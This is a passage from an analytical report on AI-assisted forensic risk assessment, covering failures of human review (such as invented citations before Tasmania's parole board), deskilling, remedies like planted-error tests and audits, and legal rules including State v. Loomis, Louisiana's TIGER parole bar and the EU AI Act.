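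The board's secretary had prepared the document, according to SmarterArticles' *Fake Case Law, Real Gag* (2026), a blog post that draws on court statements and Guardian reporting. Neill-Fraser's lawyers could not find the cases and told the Supreme Court of Tasmania so in August 2026, about fifteen months after the board had imposed the wider ban. The board withdrew the condition on 25 August, and Justice Stephen Estcourt declared the restrictions invalid on 15 September.

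His grounds were that the board had denied her procedural fairness and that the restrictions were legally unreasonable and uncertain. The state also conceded that the board had relied on the document. The decision therefore had several faults besides the false citations, and better checking of the citations alone would not have made it lawful.

The case is a useful test of human review, although it did not involve risk scores, because the errors were easy to check. Anyone with access to a legal database can find out in a few minutes whether a court judgment exists. A code for poor insight takes far longer to verify and seldom has one right answer. If a document citing invented cases could pass through a parole board, an ordinary review of item codes may well miss subtler errors.

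The people who found the error were acting for the person the document harmed, so they had a reason to look for it, and they had the time and legal training to test the document. Most prisoners and patients have no such team. Banks reports that Sarah Schwartz of the Human Rights Law Centre, which brought the challenge, warned that parole decisions happen largely behind closed doors and that errors may never come to light unless someone can afford to contest them.

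Workload may have played a part, though nobody has shown that it did. In *Need For Transparent, Effective Guardrails to Ensure Justice is Not Denied by AI Misuse*, O'Connor (2026), a Greens politician, asked the government whether budget cuts of 68 million dollars had pushed staff in the state's justice department towards AI.

Two reviews may show whether the document was an isolated failure. Banks reports that the Department of Justice has announced a review of how far AI may have informed past parole decisions. Carolino (2026), in *Tasmania Parole Board to undergo independent review of governance*, describes a second review, by the consultancy KordaMentha, which will cover any inaccurate AI-generated material put before the board and how the board analyses the information it receives.

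A partial check can mislead, as it did in a murder case in the Australian state of Victoria. CBS News' *Lawyer apologizes for fake quotes, fabricated judgments generated by AI* reports that the defence filed submissions containing invented quotations and judgments. The lawyers had checked the first citations, found them accurate and assumed that the rest were too. The prosecutor did not check them, and the judge's staff found the errors. If 4 of 20 citations are false, a random check of 3 has a 49 per cent chance of finding no false ones. A psychologist who verifies the first few items of the HCR-20 V3 and accepts the rest unchecked takes a similar but greater risk, because the historical items come first and are among the easiest to code.

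Some errors go unnoticed because they are nearly right. allAfrica's *South Africa* describes a Johannesburg judgment with at least 11 fictitious or inaccurate citations, which the losing side's lawyers raised on appeal. Some citations gave the wrong reference for a real case, while others gave the right reference but misquoted the passage. The appeal judge who examined the citations made no finding on whether the acting judge had used AI, and the court upheld the result. A reviewer of forensic codes could miss a similar error if she confirmed that a ward note of 3 May existed but did not read it.

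Court cases show that several qualified people in a row can each leave the checking to someone else. They can't be used to estimate how often review fails, because the false citations that reviewers quietly delete go unreported.

### Canada's trial of criminal profiles

Correctional Service Canada, which runs the country's federal prisons, has tried AI on a task much closer to risk assessment. When a prisoner arrives, staff go through a large volume of documents to write a criminal profile report. Aydoğan Ağlarcı (2026), relaying a report in the Toronto Star, describes a small trial in which software helped to organise and review these documents and extract information from them. The consulting firm Accenture worked on the trial under a $123,000 contract. The trial used anonymised or synthetic data, and the service said the system had not been used operationally.

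The service expected to finish its evaluation by the end of June 2026. In early June, when the report appeared, it had not decided whether to adopt the tool.

Jennifer Evans, principal at PatternPulse AI, objected that errors in such profiles are hard to detect and that they spread to later documents. She said somebody would have to check each record so closely that the checking "almost obviates the utility of the software itself". The last row of the table above supports her objection when the reviewer must find omissions. Her objection is weaker for tasks that are easy to check, such as listing the dates of earlier convictions, which a clerk can compare with the official record.

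Howard Sapers of the Canadian Civil Liberties Association raised a different problem, that the AI could copy outdated or incorrect records and so affect parole and classification decisions. A reviewer who compares the profile with the file will not catch this kind of error, because the two agree. If an old police report attributes to the prisoner an assault that his brother committed, the software will quote the report accurately and the reviewer will see that the quotation matches. Probably only the prisoner will object, and he can do so only if somebody shows him the profile.

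Synthetic files are good for measuring how accurately software extracts facts, because whoever wrote them knows the right answers. They are less useful for finding out how staff will check its output. Staff in a trial know they are being studied, and the result doesn't affect a real prisoner. The same officers might check differently in their normal work, when they have a backlog of overdue profiles.

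### Reviewers who no longer code

Today's gatekeepers have usually learnt to code by doing it. If software takes over the first reading, they will get less practice, and their successors may get hardly any. Budzyń and colleagues' 2025 study, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, found signs of lost skill at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors spot growths in the bowel. In examinations done without AI, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4 per cent of patients before the centres introduced the software and 22.4 per cent afterwards.

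The study was observational, so differences between the patients or a heavier workload may explain some of the fall. Spotting a growth on a moving image is also a different skill from judging whether a patient understands his illness. Still, the doctors were experienced, and the fall appeared within months.

A loss of skill could be harder to notice in forensic work. A colonoscopy service can count the adenomas its doctors find, but a secure hospital that has stopped coding risk assessments by hand has no independent ratings to compare with the AI's. If its psychologists agreed with the software more each year, the hospital could not tell whether the software had improved or the psychologists had become less able to spot its errors.

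### Ways to make review work

The most obvious protection is for the psychologist to code the file before she sees the AI's answer, as in the five-step procedure. Fogliato and colleagues tested this order on 19 veterinary radiologists in *Who Goes First?* (2022). Radiologists who had to record a provisional answer before seeing the AI's were less likely to agree with it afterwards, whether it was right or wrong. Recording an answer first therefore preserves independence, but it also makes people less likely to accept a valid correction. It saves no coding time either, so a service will probably reserve it for cases in which an error would do the most harm.

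A cheaper remedy is to require the model to give a quotation and page number for every item. Ordinary search software can check that the quoted words appear in the file and remove invented quotations before a reviewer sees them. The reviewer must still read around each quotation, because "I will kill her" may come from a sentence in which the man denies having said it. For items marked absent, the service could ask the model to list the passages that came closest to counting. The reviewer could then check those passages, though this will not help if the model missed the crucial one. Researchers have checked the accuracy of models' quotations and summaries, but this does not show whether quotations help forensic reviewers catch more errors.

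Using a second language model as the checker is less safe than it looks, because models tend to make the same mistakes. At least one Australian commission requires anyone who uses generative AI for submissions to verify the legal authorities cited, and forbids using another generative AI tool to do so (Carter Newell, *The Chatbot Made Me Do It*).

Repeat runs have been tested only on a small scale in forensic work, in the TRAP-18 study, where codes that changed between runs pointed to some of the errors but not all. A reviewer can use repeat runs to decide where to look first. They become harmful if she treats every stable code as correct, because she is then least likely to examine the errors that remain.

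A forensic service could test its reviewer by changing a few of the AI's codes before the review and checking whether the psychologist corrects them. If it planted 40 errors in a year and she caught 26, her catch rate would be 65 per cent, give or take about 15 percentage points. Airport security already uses this method, inserting images of weapons into the X-rays of harmless bags. One reason to plant errors is that people miss more of what they rarely see. *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Wolfe and colleagues, 2005) reported a laboratory experiment in which people missed 7 per cent of targets when half of the images contained one, but 30 per cent when only one image in a hundred did.

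The service would have to make someone responsible for revealing and removing every planted error before the report was sent out. The planted errors would also have to resemble the model's real ones, because a reviewer who notices that a 38-year-old man's age is given as 83 might still not notice that the report leaves out a threat. Nobody seems to have tested the method in forensic assessment yet.

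An audit measures the errors that remain after review. Each year the service could draw 30 reviewed files at random and have a second psychologist code them without seeing the AI's codes or the final ones. That gives 600 item codes. If 15 of the final codes are wrong, the remaining error rate is 2.5 per cent, with a margin of error of a little over one percentage point, or more if the errors cluster. At three hours a file, the audit would take about 90 hours. It comes too late for the people in those files unless the service reopens their cases. But it shows whether review is working and gives the second psychologist regular practice in coding by hand.

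All of these measures take time, and a service that adopts AI to clear a backlog has usually committed that time elsewhere. If a manager expects eight assessments a week from a psychologist who used to complete three, that workload determines how closely she can check them, whatever the written policy requires. The service could instead fix the hours for review before it sets the new caseload, based on how long careful checking took in its own pilot. Nobody appears to have compared how many errors forensic reviewers catch in ten minutes, forty minutes and three hours, although a hospital could run that experiment with a few dozen closed files and a list of known mistakes.

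## Who answers for the opinion: law and professional rules

A court will treat the opinion in a report as that of the psychologist who signed it, even if she had only ten minutes to check the AI's codes. Professional rules limit how she may produce a risk score, and the law limits what a court or prison may do with it. These limits vary widely from place to place. In Wisconsin, a judge may look at a score but must be able to justify the sentence without it. In Louisiana, a prisoner's score can rule out parole before anyone considers his case.

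### *State v. Loomis*

Wisconsin prosecutors accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty only to two lesser charges, attempting to flee a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without the owner's consent. The background report for his sentencing included COMPAS charts, which rate the risk of pretrial, general and violent reoffending from 1 to 10. Loomis scored high on all three. The report also included a warning that the scores were not meant to determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long. The judge nevertheless cited them, along with the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's record on supervision, when he ruled out probation. He sentenced Loomis to six years in prison and five years of supervision.

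Loomis appealed, arguing that the use of COMPAS violated his right to due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair legal procedure. Northpointe kept its method secret, so he could not test whether the score was accurate. He also argued that his sentence was not individualized, because the score compared him with a group, and he objected that the score took his sex into account. His expert witness, David Thompson, told the trial court that judges did not know whether the comparison group came from Wisconsin, New York or California.

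The Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled 7–0 against Loomis (Wisconsin Law Journal, 2016). In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis*, Justice Ann Walsh Bradley (2016) wrote that a judge may consider a COMPAS score if independent factors support the sentence, but may not use the score to determine whether someone goes to prison or how severe the sentence is.

The court also required a written warning to judges with every score, as ProPublica's *State High Court Rules On Crime Predictor* (2016) emphasised. The warning states that the developer keeps the scoring method secret and that a score based on group data cannot show which individuals will reoffend. It also states that some studies have questioned how COMPAS classifies minority offenders, that nobody had yet validated it on Wisconsin's population, and that its developer did not design it for sentencing.

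These limits are hard to enforce. The trial judge said that he used the scores only to corroborate his findings and would have passed the same sentence without them. If the scores in fact tipped him from probation to prison, he used them in the way the ruling forbids. He may not know whether they did, because someone who has seen three high ratings cannot easily tell what he would have thought without them.

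In *State v. Eric L. Loomis*, Justice Shirley Abrahamson joined the majority but added that a judge must set out a meaningful process of reasoning on the record. An appeal court can at least examine written reasons. They would be stronger evidence of independent judgement if the judge drafted them before seeing the risk score, just as a psychologist's codes are stronger evidence if she records them before seeing the AI's.

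The ruling also relied on Loomis's ability to check his own answers and the criminal record behind his score. A person whose 900-page file a language model has coded can make a similar check only if somebody shows him which passages produced which codes.

### Louisiana's bar on parole

Louisiana went much further by making a low-risk rating a condition of parole. Under the Louisiana Legislature's *RS 15:574.2*, the rating must come from a validated instrument that the head of the corrections department has approved. The parole panel must also vote unanimously, and the prisoner must meet four other conditions: three years without a major disciplinary offence, 100 hours of pre-release courses if his prison offers them, any substance-abuse treatment that applies to him, and a completed educational or job-skills programme. The governor signed the bill, the Louisiana Legislature's *SB 5* (2024),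 in March 2024.

The statute does not name an instrument, but the department uses one called TIGER (Targeted Interventions to Greater Enhance Re-entry). ProPublica described the case of Calvin Alexander, a nearly blind 70-year-old in a wheelchair who was serving 20 years on drug charges. He had taken anger management classes, learned a trade and enrolled in drug treatment. Two months before his parole hearing, prison officials wrote that his moderate score had made him ineligible. The board cancelled at least 70 hearings for this reason between August and mid-December 2024. About 13,000 prisoners, nearly half the state's total, have moderate or high scores, though some of them could not have applied for parole anyway.

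The statute sets four conditions for parole eligibility besides the TIGER score, although ProPublica calls the score the sole measure. A moderate score is enough to keep a prisoner in, but a low score alone does not get anyone released. Paroles fell from an average of 32 a month in 2023 to six a month after the law took effect. TIGER's share of that fall is unknown because the same law also requires a unanimous vote and a longer clean record.

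Keith Nordyke, one of TIGER's creators, says it was meant to direct counselling and training to the prisoners most likely to reoffend. Like COMPAS, it was first used to plan help and is now used to restrict liberty. Most of its factors are static, such as age at first arrest and earlier parole revocations, and it includes nothing about what a prisoner has done to rehabilitate himself. These limits matter a lot to a prisoner trying to show a parole board that he has changed, though they may matter little when staff are choosing who should get counselling.

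Alonzo Allen, who also had a moderate score, had that chance in 2021. At his hearing, a board member asked, "Is it possible that this instrument might be wrong?" A prison warden who knew Allen was able to describe how he had changed, which the board could take into account. The board released him unanimously, and nearly four years later he was sober and working as a truck driver. His success does not prove that the score was wrong, since many people with a moderate risk never reoffend.

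Louisiana's new law allows no overrides of the score. Its supporters could argue that overrides usually make a score's predictions worse, but that is a reason to restrict overrides rather than ban them. Alexander's disabilities are the kind of unusual fact that might justify an override. They don't rule out another drug offence, so a board might still have refused him parole, but under the new law it could not consider his disabilities.

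The bill's author, Patrick McMath, said it would make the system more efficient because unrealistic applications were crowding out deserving ones. But ProPublica reported that the number of cases the board heard had already fallen by 40 per cent between 2016 and 2023.

### Michigan's security levels

The Michigan Department of Corrections plans to start testing a new classification system on 1 December 2026 at selected men's prisons. *New Prisoner Classification System Announced By MDOC* (Mathews, 2026) reprints the department's announcement. Recidiviz, a non-profit technology organisation, helped develop the system, which will place prisoners in one of four security levels. A higher level brings closer supervision and less freedom of movement, and may reduce access to job training and education.

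The department expects the system to predict violence about 30 per cent more accurately, but the figure means little without knowing how accuracy is measured. If the current AUC were 0.60, a 30 per cent increase would raise it to 0.78, but closing 30 per cent of the gap to a perfect score would raise it only to 0.72. The Bulgarian news report *Затворите в САЩ поверяват оценката на затворниците на AI* (Dir.bg) says it is unclear how the department reached the figure. It adds that a panel of prison staff has set the levels until now, and that the new system will not decide parole.

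FOX 2 Detroit's *Michigan prisons using AI to determine inmate potential for violence* reports that prisoners will receive a level in real time, based on the system's determination, instead of at scheduled reviews. The announcement does not explain whether staff may depart from that level or how a prisoner can challenge it. Faster updates could help a prisoner whose behaviour has improved, but they could also send another to a stricter unit over a disputed incident before anyone has heard his side.

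| Place | What the score affects | Who may depart from it |
|---|---|---|
| Wisconsin | Sentencing, as one consideration among others | The judge, who needs independent reasons for the sentence |
| Louisiana | Whether a prisoner can receive parole | Nobody on the parole panel |
| Michigan (pilot) | Security level in prison | Not stated in the announcement |

### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act bans some uses of AI and regulates others as "high-risk". Since February 2025, Article 5 has prohibited AI systems that use only profiling or an assessment of personality traits to predict whether a person will commit a crime. Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as their behaviour or reliability.

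The ban in Article 5 would not normally cover an assessment of the man who stabbed his neighbour, because it starts from a known act of violence and a psychologist examines the evidence. A prison would come close to what the article forbids if it had software score the PCL-R and predicted reoffending from the total alone. Although several PCL-R items concern past offending, the instrument measures personality.

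The high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the EU AI Act include AI used by law enforcement authorities, or on their behalf, to assess the risk that someone will offend or reoffend, provided the assessment is not based solely on profiling. The Act counts public bodies that carry out criminal penalties as law enforcement authorities, which should include prison and probation services. Annex III separately lists AI that helps courts research and interpret facts.

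A psychologist who adds up a Static-99R score by hand is not using an AI system, so the Act does not apply to her. If a language model codes the ten items for a probation service, the Act probably does apply. The supplier might invoke Article 6, which exempts software that performs only a narrow procedural or preparatory task, but never software that profiles people. Judging from a man's records whether he lacks insight looks very much like profiling, far more so than coding his age at release.

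Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design a high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. These people must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the article names explicitly. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

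Awareness is a modest standard, since wrong AI advice misled even doctors trained in using AI in the Pakistani trial. Article 14 does not require a hospital to measure how many errors its reviewers catch, so a hospital could formally comply even if they catch very few.

The duty to keep records is also too weak for forensic work, since organisations must keep a system's automatic logs for a minimum of only six months. In the Tasmanian parole case, the invented citations came to light about fifteen months after the wider ban. A hospital that deleted its logs after six months could not have reconstructed what happened. Hospitals would do better to keep the logs for as long as the clinical file.

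Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation when an organisation relies on the output of a high-risk system to make a decision that seriously affects them. The explanation must cover the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. This could help prisoners and patients, but they have to know that the organisation used AI before they can ask for an explanation.

An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the start of the high-risk duties for the uses in Annex III from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Separate EU rules on data protection in criminal justice already restrict decisions based solely on automated processing. A member state that authorises such decisions must provide safeguards, including at least a right to human intervention. A parole bar like Louisiana's would be hard to reconcile with these rules.

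### Private experts under the Act

Whether the high-risk duties apply to a privately instructed expert seems to depend on who instructs her. If a probation service hires the psychologist to assess reoffending, she is working on behalf of a law enforcement authority. If a court appoints her, an AI system that extracts facts for her report may count as assisting the court. If the defence hires her, neither category clearly applies. Two psychologists on opposite sides could therefore run the same file through the same model, and only one might have to comply with the high-risk rules.

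This is difficult to justify from the assessed person's point of view, because a mistake by his own expert can harm him as much as one by the prosecution's. The defence expert does have other obligations, since Article 5 is not limited to public authorities and data protection law covers the file whoever pays her.

An expert who builds her own tool could take on much heavier duties. Under Article 25, someone who changes the purpose of a general-purpose AI system so that it becomes high-risk legally becomes its provider. A psychologist who set up an ordinary chatbot to assess the risk of reoffending for a prison service might therefore have to produce technical documentation, manage risks throughout the system's life and show that it complies with the Act, which few people in private practice could do alone.

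Secure hospitals are another borderline case because they provide health care but, in countries such as Sweden, may also be carrying out a criminal court's order. The man in the running example would probably not benefit from the Act if his tribunal sat in England, which is outside the EU.

### Defending AI-coded items in court

In US federal courts and most states, a judge decides whether expert evidence is reliable enough to admit. Under the main standard, from *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the judge considers whether the expert's method is testable, has a known error rate, has been reviewed by other specialists, and is generally accepted in the field. A few states use the older *Frye* standard, which depends on general acceptance.

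*Implications for Artificial Intelligence in Forensic Psychological Practice and Board Certification* (Hodges et al., American Board of Professional Psychology, 2024) applied both standards to AI and found no research, case law or official position suggesting that forensic psychologists generally accepted its use. Researchers have since published more, but a study of one TRAP-18 case and a pilot with ten invented patients would not help an expert much under cross-examination.

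Suppose a language model coded the HCR-20 V3 for the man who stabbed his neighbour, and the psychologist relied on its codes. If a lawyer asks how often the model is wrong about insight, the psychologist needs results from the same model version, given the same instructions, on similar files that trained people have also coded. A good kappa for depression or psychosis symptoms would not be enough.

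The evaluator is in a stronger position if she coded the file herself first and then used the model to check her codes. She can defend each code from the records and the interview. Coding first therefore has a legal advantage as well as a psychological one, because the court can accept her opinion without first deciding whether the software is reliable. She must still explain any code she changed after seeing the AI's output.

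Whichever order the expert used, the other side needs to know the model and version, the instructions and item definitions, the documents the model was given and the output of every run. It also needs the expert's own codes from before and after she saw that output. The number of runs matters because codes can vary between them, as they did in the TRAP-18 study, and an expert who disclosed only the best of five runs would mislead the court.

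Developers may resist disclosure. McSherry (2025), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment and Expert Evidence*, warns that private companies' secret algorithms raise ethical and legal problems for risk evidence. In *State v. Pickett* (2021), a company claimed the source code of its DNA software was a trade secret. According to the American Board of Professional Psychology's article, the company eventually had to release the code for review under seal.

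Source code would reveal less about a language model, because its answers depend mainly on billions of numbers set during training. The defence would often learn more by running the same file through the same version with different instructions. But suppliers retire old versions, so this may be impossible by the time of an appeal unless the hospital runs its own copy.

Admissibility rules also offer only limited protection. Lawyers rarely challenge the HCR-20, and the 2024 article warns that AI may also go unchallenged because judges and jurors may assume that mental health experts are accurate and unbiased. The Federal Rules of Evidence do not apply at sentencing, and parole boards usually work under looser rules than trial courts. Strict reliability tests therefore matter most in hearings such as civil commitment trials, where a court decides whether to detain someone as dangerous after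 his sentence has ended.

### Proposed Rule 707

Proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707 would apply to machine output that a party offers without an expert. The National Law Review's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* explains that this output would have to meet the same four requirements as expert testimony under Rule 702. It would have to help the judge or jury, rest on sufficient facts or data, come from reliable methods, and reflect the application of those methods to the case. A lawyer who submitted an AI risk score without calling a psychologist would still have to meet these requirements.

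The proposed rule would change little for a psychologist who testifies about AI-coded items, because Rule 702 already applies to her. The US Department of Justice opposes the whole proposal on similar grounds, arguing in a 13-page letter that existing rules are adequate, according to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*. On the other side, civil and criminal lawyers have warned that judges already accept AI evidence at face value.

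Much of the dispute is about definitions. The American Association for Justice fears that the term "machine-generated evidence" would subject routine location data and surveillance footage to the stricter test. Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, has suggested "computer-generated conclusions" instead. That wording suits forensic work better, because it would cover an AI's finding that a patient lacks insight but not a scanned copy of his ward notes.

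The proposal has stalled. The advisory committee on evidence voted 8 to 1 in May 2025 to publish it, and the public comment period ended in February 2026. In May 2026, the committee agreed to a long delay while it studied a survey of nearly 1,000 judges and organised a symposium (Overley (2026), in *Judiciary Panel Punts AI Rules, Mulls Judges' Survey Results*). In June 2026, the committee above it sent the draft back for revision and further study. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project.

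The National Law Review's *Ai Forensic Tools* (2026) predicts that if a later version passes, there will be hearings about training data, validation and error rates, which some vendors would be reluctant to disclose. A hospital could prepare now by refusing to buy a tool whose developer won't provide this information.

### What professional bodies require

Professional codes assigned responsibility for automated scoring long before language models existed. Under the American Psychological Association's Ethics Code, psychologists remain responsible for how they apply and interpret a test even if they use an automated service to score it. The association's 2025 guidance on AI in health service psychology also calls for human oversight, professional judgement, consent, privacy protection, and checks for accuracy and bias.

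Under the ethics guidelines of the American Academy of Psychiatry and the Law, forensic psychiatrists should distinguish verified from unverified information, and facts from inferences. By that standard, an AI summary is unverified until someone has compared it with the file. The British Psychological Society's Code of Ethics and Conduct sets out the more general principles of respect, competence, responsibility and integrity.

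In South Africa, the Health Professions Council (HPCSA) registers and can discipline practitioners. BizCommunity's *Why AI Cannot Replace Human Judgment In Psycho-Legal Work*, an opinion article about industrial psychologists, cites HPCSA rules that make practitioners personally accountable for their reports. It adds that AI suppliers exclude liability for professional use, so the practitioner bears the consequences if the software invents a fact. The article also claims that no publicly available AI system meets the required standards for encryption, consent and auditing. That may be true of consumer chatbots, but it has little bearing on a system that a hospital runs itself.

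Competence includes knowing enough to recognise a bad answer. Hodges and colleagues asked ChatGPT to interpret a score of 10 on the Inventory of Legal Knowledge, a test of 61 two-choice questions that detects people who pretend not to understand court proceedings. ChatGPT replied that the score showed a severely limited understanding of the law. But someone who guessed every answer would get about 30 right, and would have only about a 1 in 20 million chance of getting 10 or fewer. The score suggests that the person knew the right answers and avoided them to fake a deficit. The example dates from 2024, but a psychologist who did not know how the test works could make the same mistake by trusting a newer model.

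Consent is complicated because a court can order a man to be assessed whether or not he agrees. The psychologist must still explain what she will do. If she uses AI, this includes telling him that software will read his records, who will be able to see them, and who will make the final judgement. The use of AI is optional even when the assessment is not. If he objects, she can code the file by hand in a few hours, so a service could offer him a real choice.

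Removing names from a file does not always protect confidentiality. If local newspapers reported that a man stabbed his neighbour during a psychotic episode, the date and town in his file may be enough to identify him. According to the BizCommunity article, HPCSA rules require explicit consent and strong security before a practitioner discloses sensitive information to a third party, and uploading records to a foreign server without consent can break South African data protection law.

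All these rules hold the individual psychologist responsible. That gives her a reason to be careful, but her employer usually chooses the software and sets the caseload. If she misses an error because her caseload left no time for checking, a disciplinary hearing does not fix the caseload.

### Test manuals and licences

A language model codes better when given precise item definitions, which are often in a copyrighted manual. Anrich van Stryp, a lawyer quoted in the BizCommunity article, says that under South African law, uploading test materials to an AI platform without prior consent infringes copyright and breaches contractual duties of confidentiality. Copyright exceptions differ between countries, but even where one applies, a psychologist may be bound by the publisher's terms she accepted when she bought the manual. The American Psychological Association's code also requires psychologists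 to make reasonable efforts to keep test materials secure.

The coding rules for the Static-99R are freely available online, but the HCR-20 V3, PCL-R and TRAP-18 are proprietary, so a service should get the publisher's written permission before it enters any of their manuals into a model. The permission should specify which system the service may use, whether the supplier may store the text or train on it, and whether an outside auditor may see the definitions.

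Acklin and colleagues could write their teaching guide to the TRAP-18 with the instrument's owner as a co-author. An ordinary hospital does not have that advantage. It might paraphrase the definitions to avoid copying the manual, but it would then be using a slightly different instrument, which it would have to validate. The publisher might still object.

A publisher could settle the copyright question by selling an approved AI coder for its own test. But the company would profit from favourable results, so somebody else should check the AI coder's accuracy.

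### Dividing the responsibility

Most rules name one responsible professional, but the work needs several kinds of expertise and some of the roles conflict. A service that uses AI for forensic coding needs someone in each role.

| Role | What the person does | Who could do it |
|---|---|---|
| Validator of the tool | Tests each version on local files, sets a minimum accuracy for each item, and can refuse or withdraw the tool | A research psychologist and a statistician with no financial interest in it |
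| Case gatekeeper | Interviews the person, checks or rejects the codes, weighs the evidence and signs the opinion | A forensic psychologist or psychiatrist trained in the instrument |
| Record keeper | Preserves the inputs, outputs and changes, and sends out corrections | A medical records or information governance officer |
| Independent auditor | Recodes a random sample of finished files and publishes the error rate | A psychologist from another service, or an inspectorate |
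| Reviewer of objections | Hears the assessed person's challenge and can order a correction or a new opinion | A senior clinician who took no part in the case |

The psychologist acting as gatekeeper cannot do the validator's job during an assessment. She cannot learn from one file whether a model misses one threat in fifty, just as a doctor cannot discover a drug's rare side effects from one patient. If the validator approved an unreliable tool, the hospital should answer for that decision, while the psychologist should answer for what she could reasonably have checked in the case.

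Auditors need to be independent of the manager who bought the software, who would be embarrassed by a poor result. They also need access to files that drew no complaint, since people without lawyers seldom discover an error. A small hospital with two psychologists could exchange files with another hospital, and several services could pay for a joint validation. Each service would still have to test the tool on some of its own records, because patients and note-keeping differ between services.

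The record keeper's work becomes important when someone finds an error. Suppose the tribunal's patient sees his codes three weeks before the hearing. The AI has marked recent violent threats as present and cited a ward note in which "he" threatened a nurse. The patient says "he" refers to the man in the next room. The reviewer of objections reads the whole note, agrees, and orders a correction. The record keeper then has to find every document that repeated the error, including the draft risk formulation and any copy already with the tribunal.

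After correcting the code, the psychologist should also reconsider the risk level, because she may have based part of her overall judgement on the original code. She should record whether the level changed and, if she leaves it the same, explain which other evidence supports it.

The patient also needs a way to contest an inference that rests on accurate facts. He may agree that he stopped his medication six years ago but dispute that this shows poor insight. A database cannot settle that disagreement, but the reviewer can ask a second clinician to interview him, and the tribunal can hear both opinions. He needs the codes and the supporting passages early enough to respond, in language he understands, and an advocate if he cannot prepare the challenge himself. When reporters questioned Calvin Alexander, who cannot read or write, he had to dictate his answers to another prisoner.
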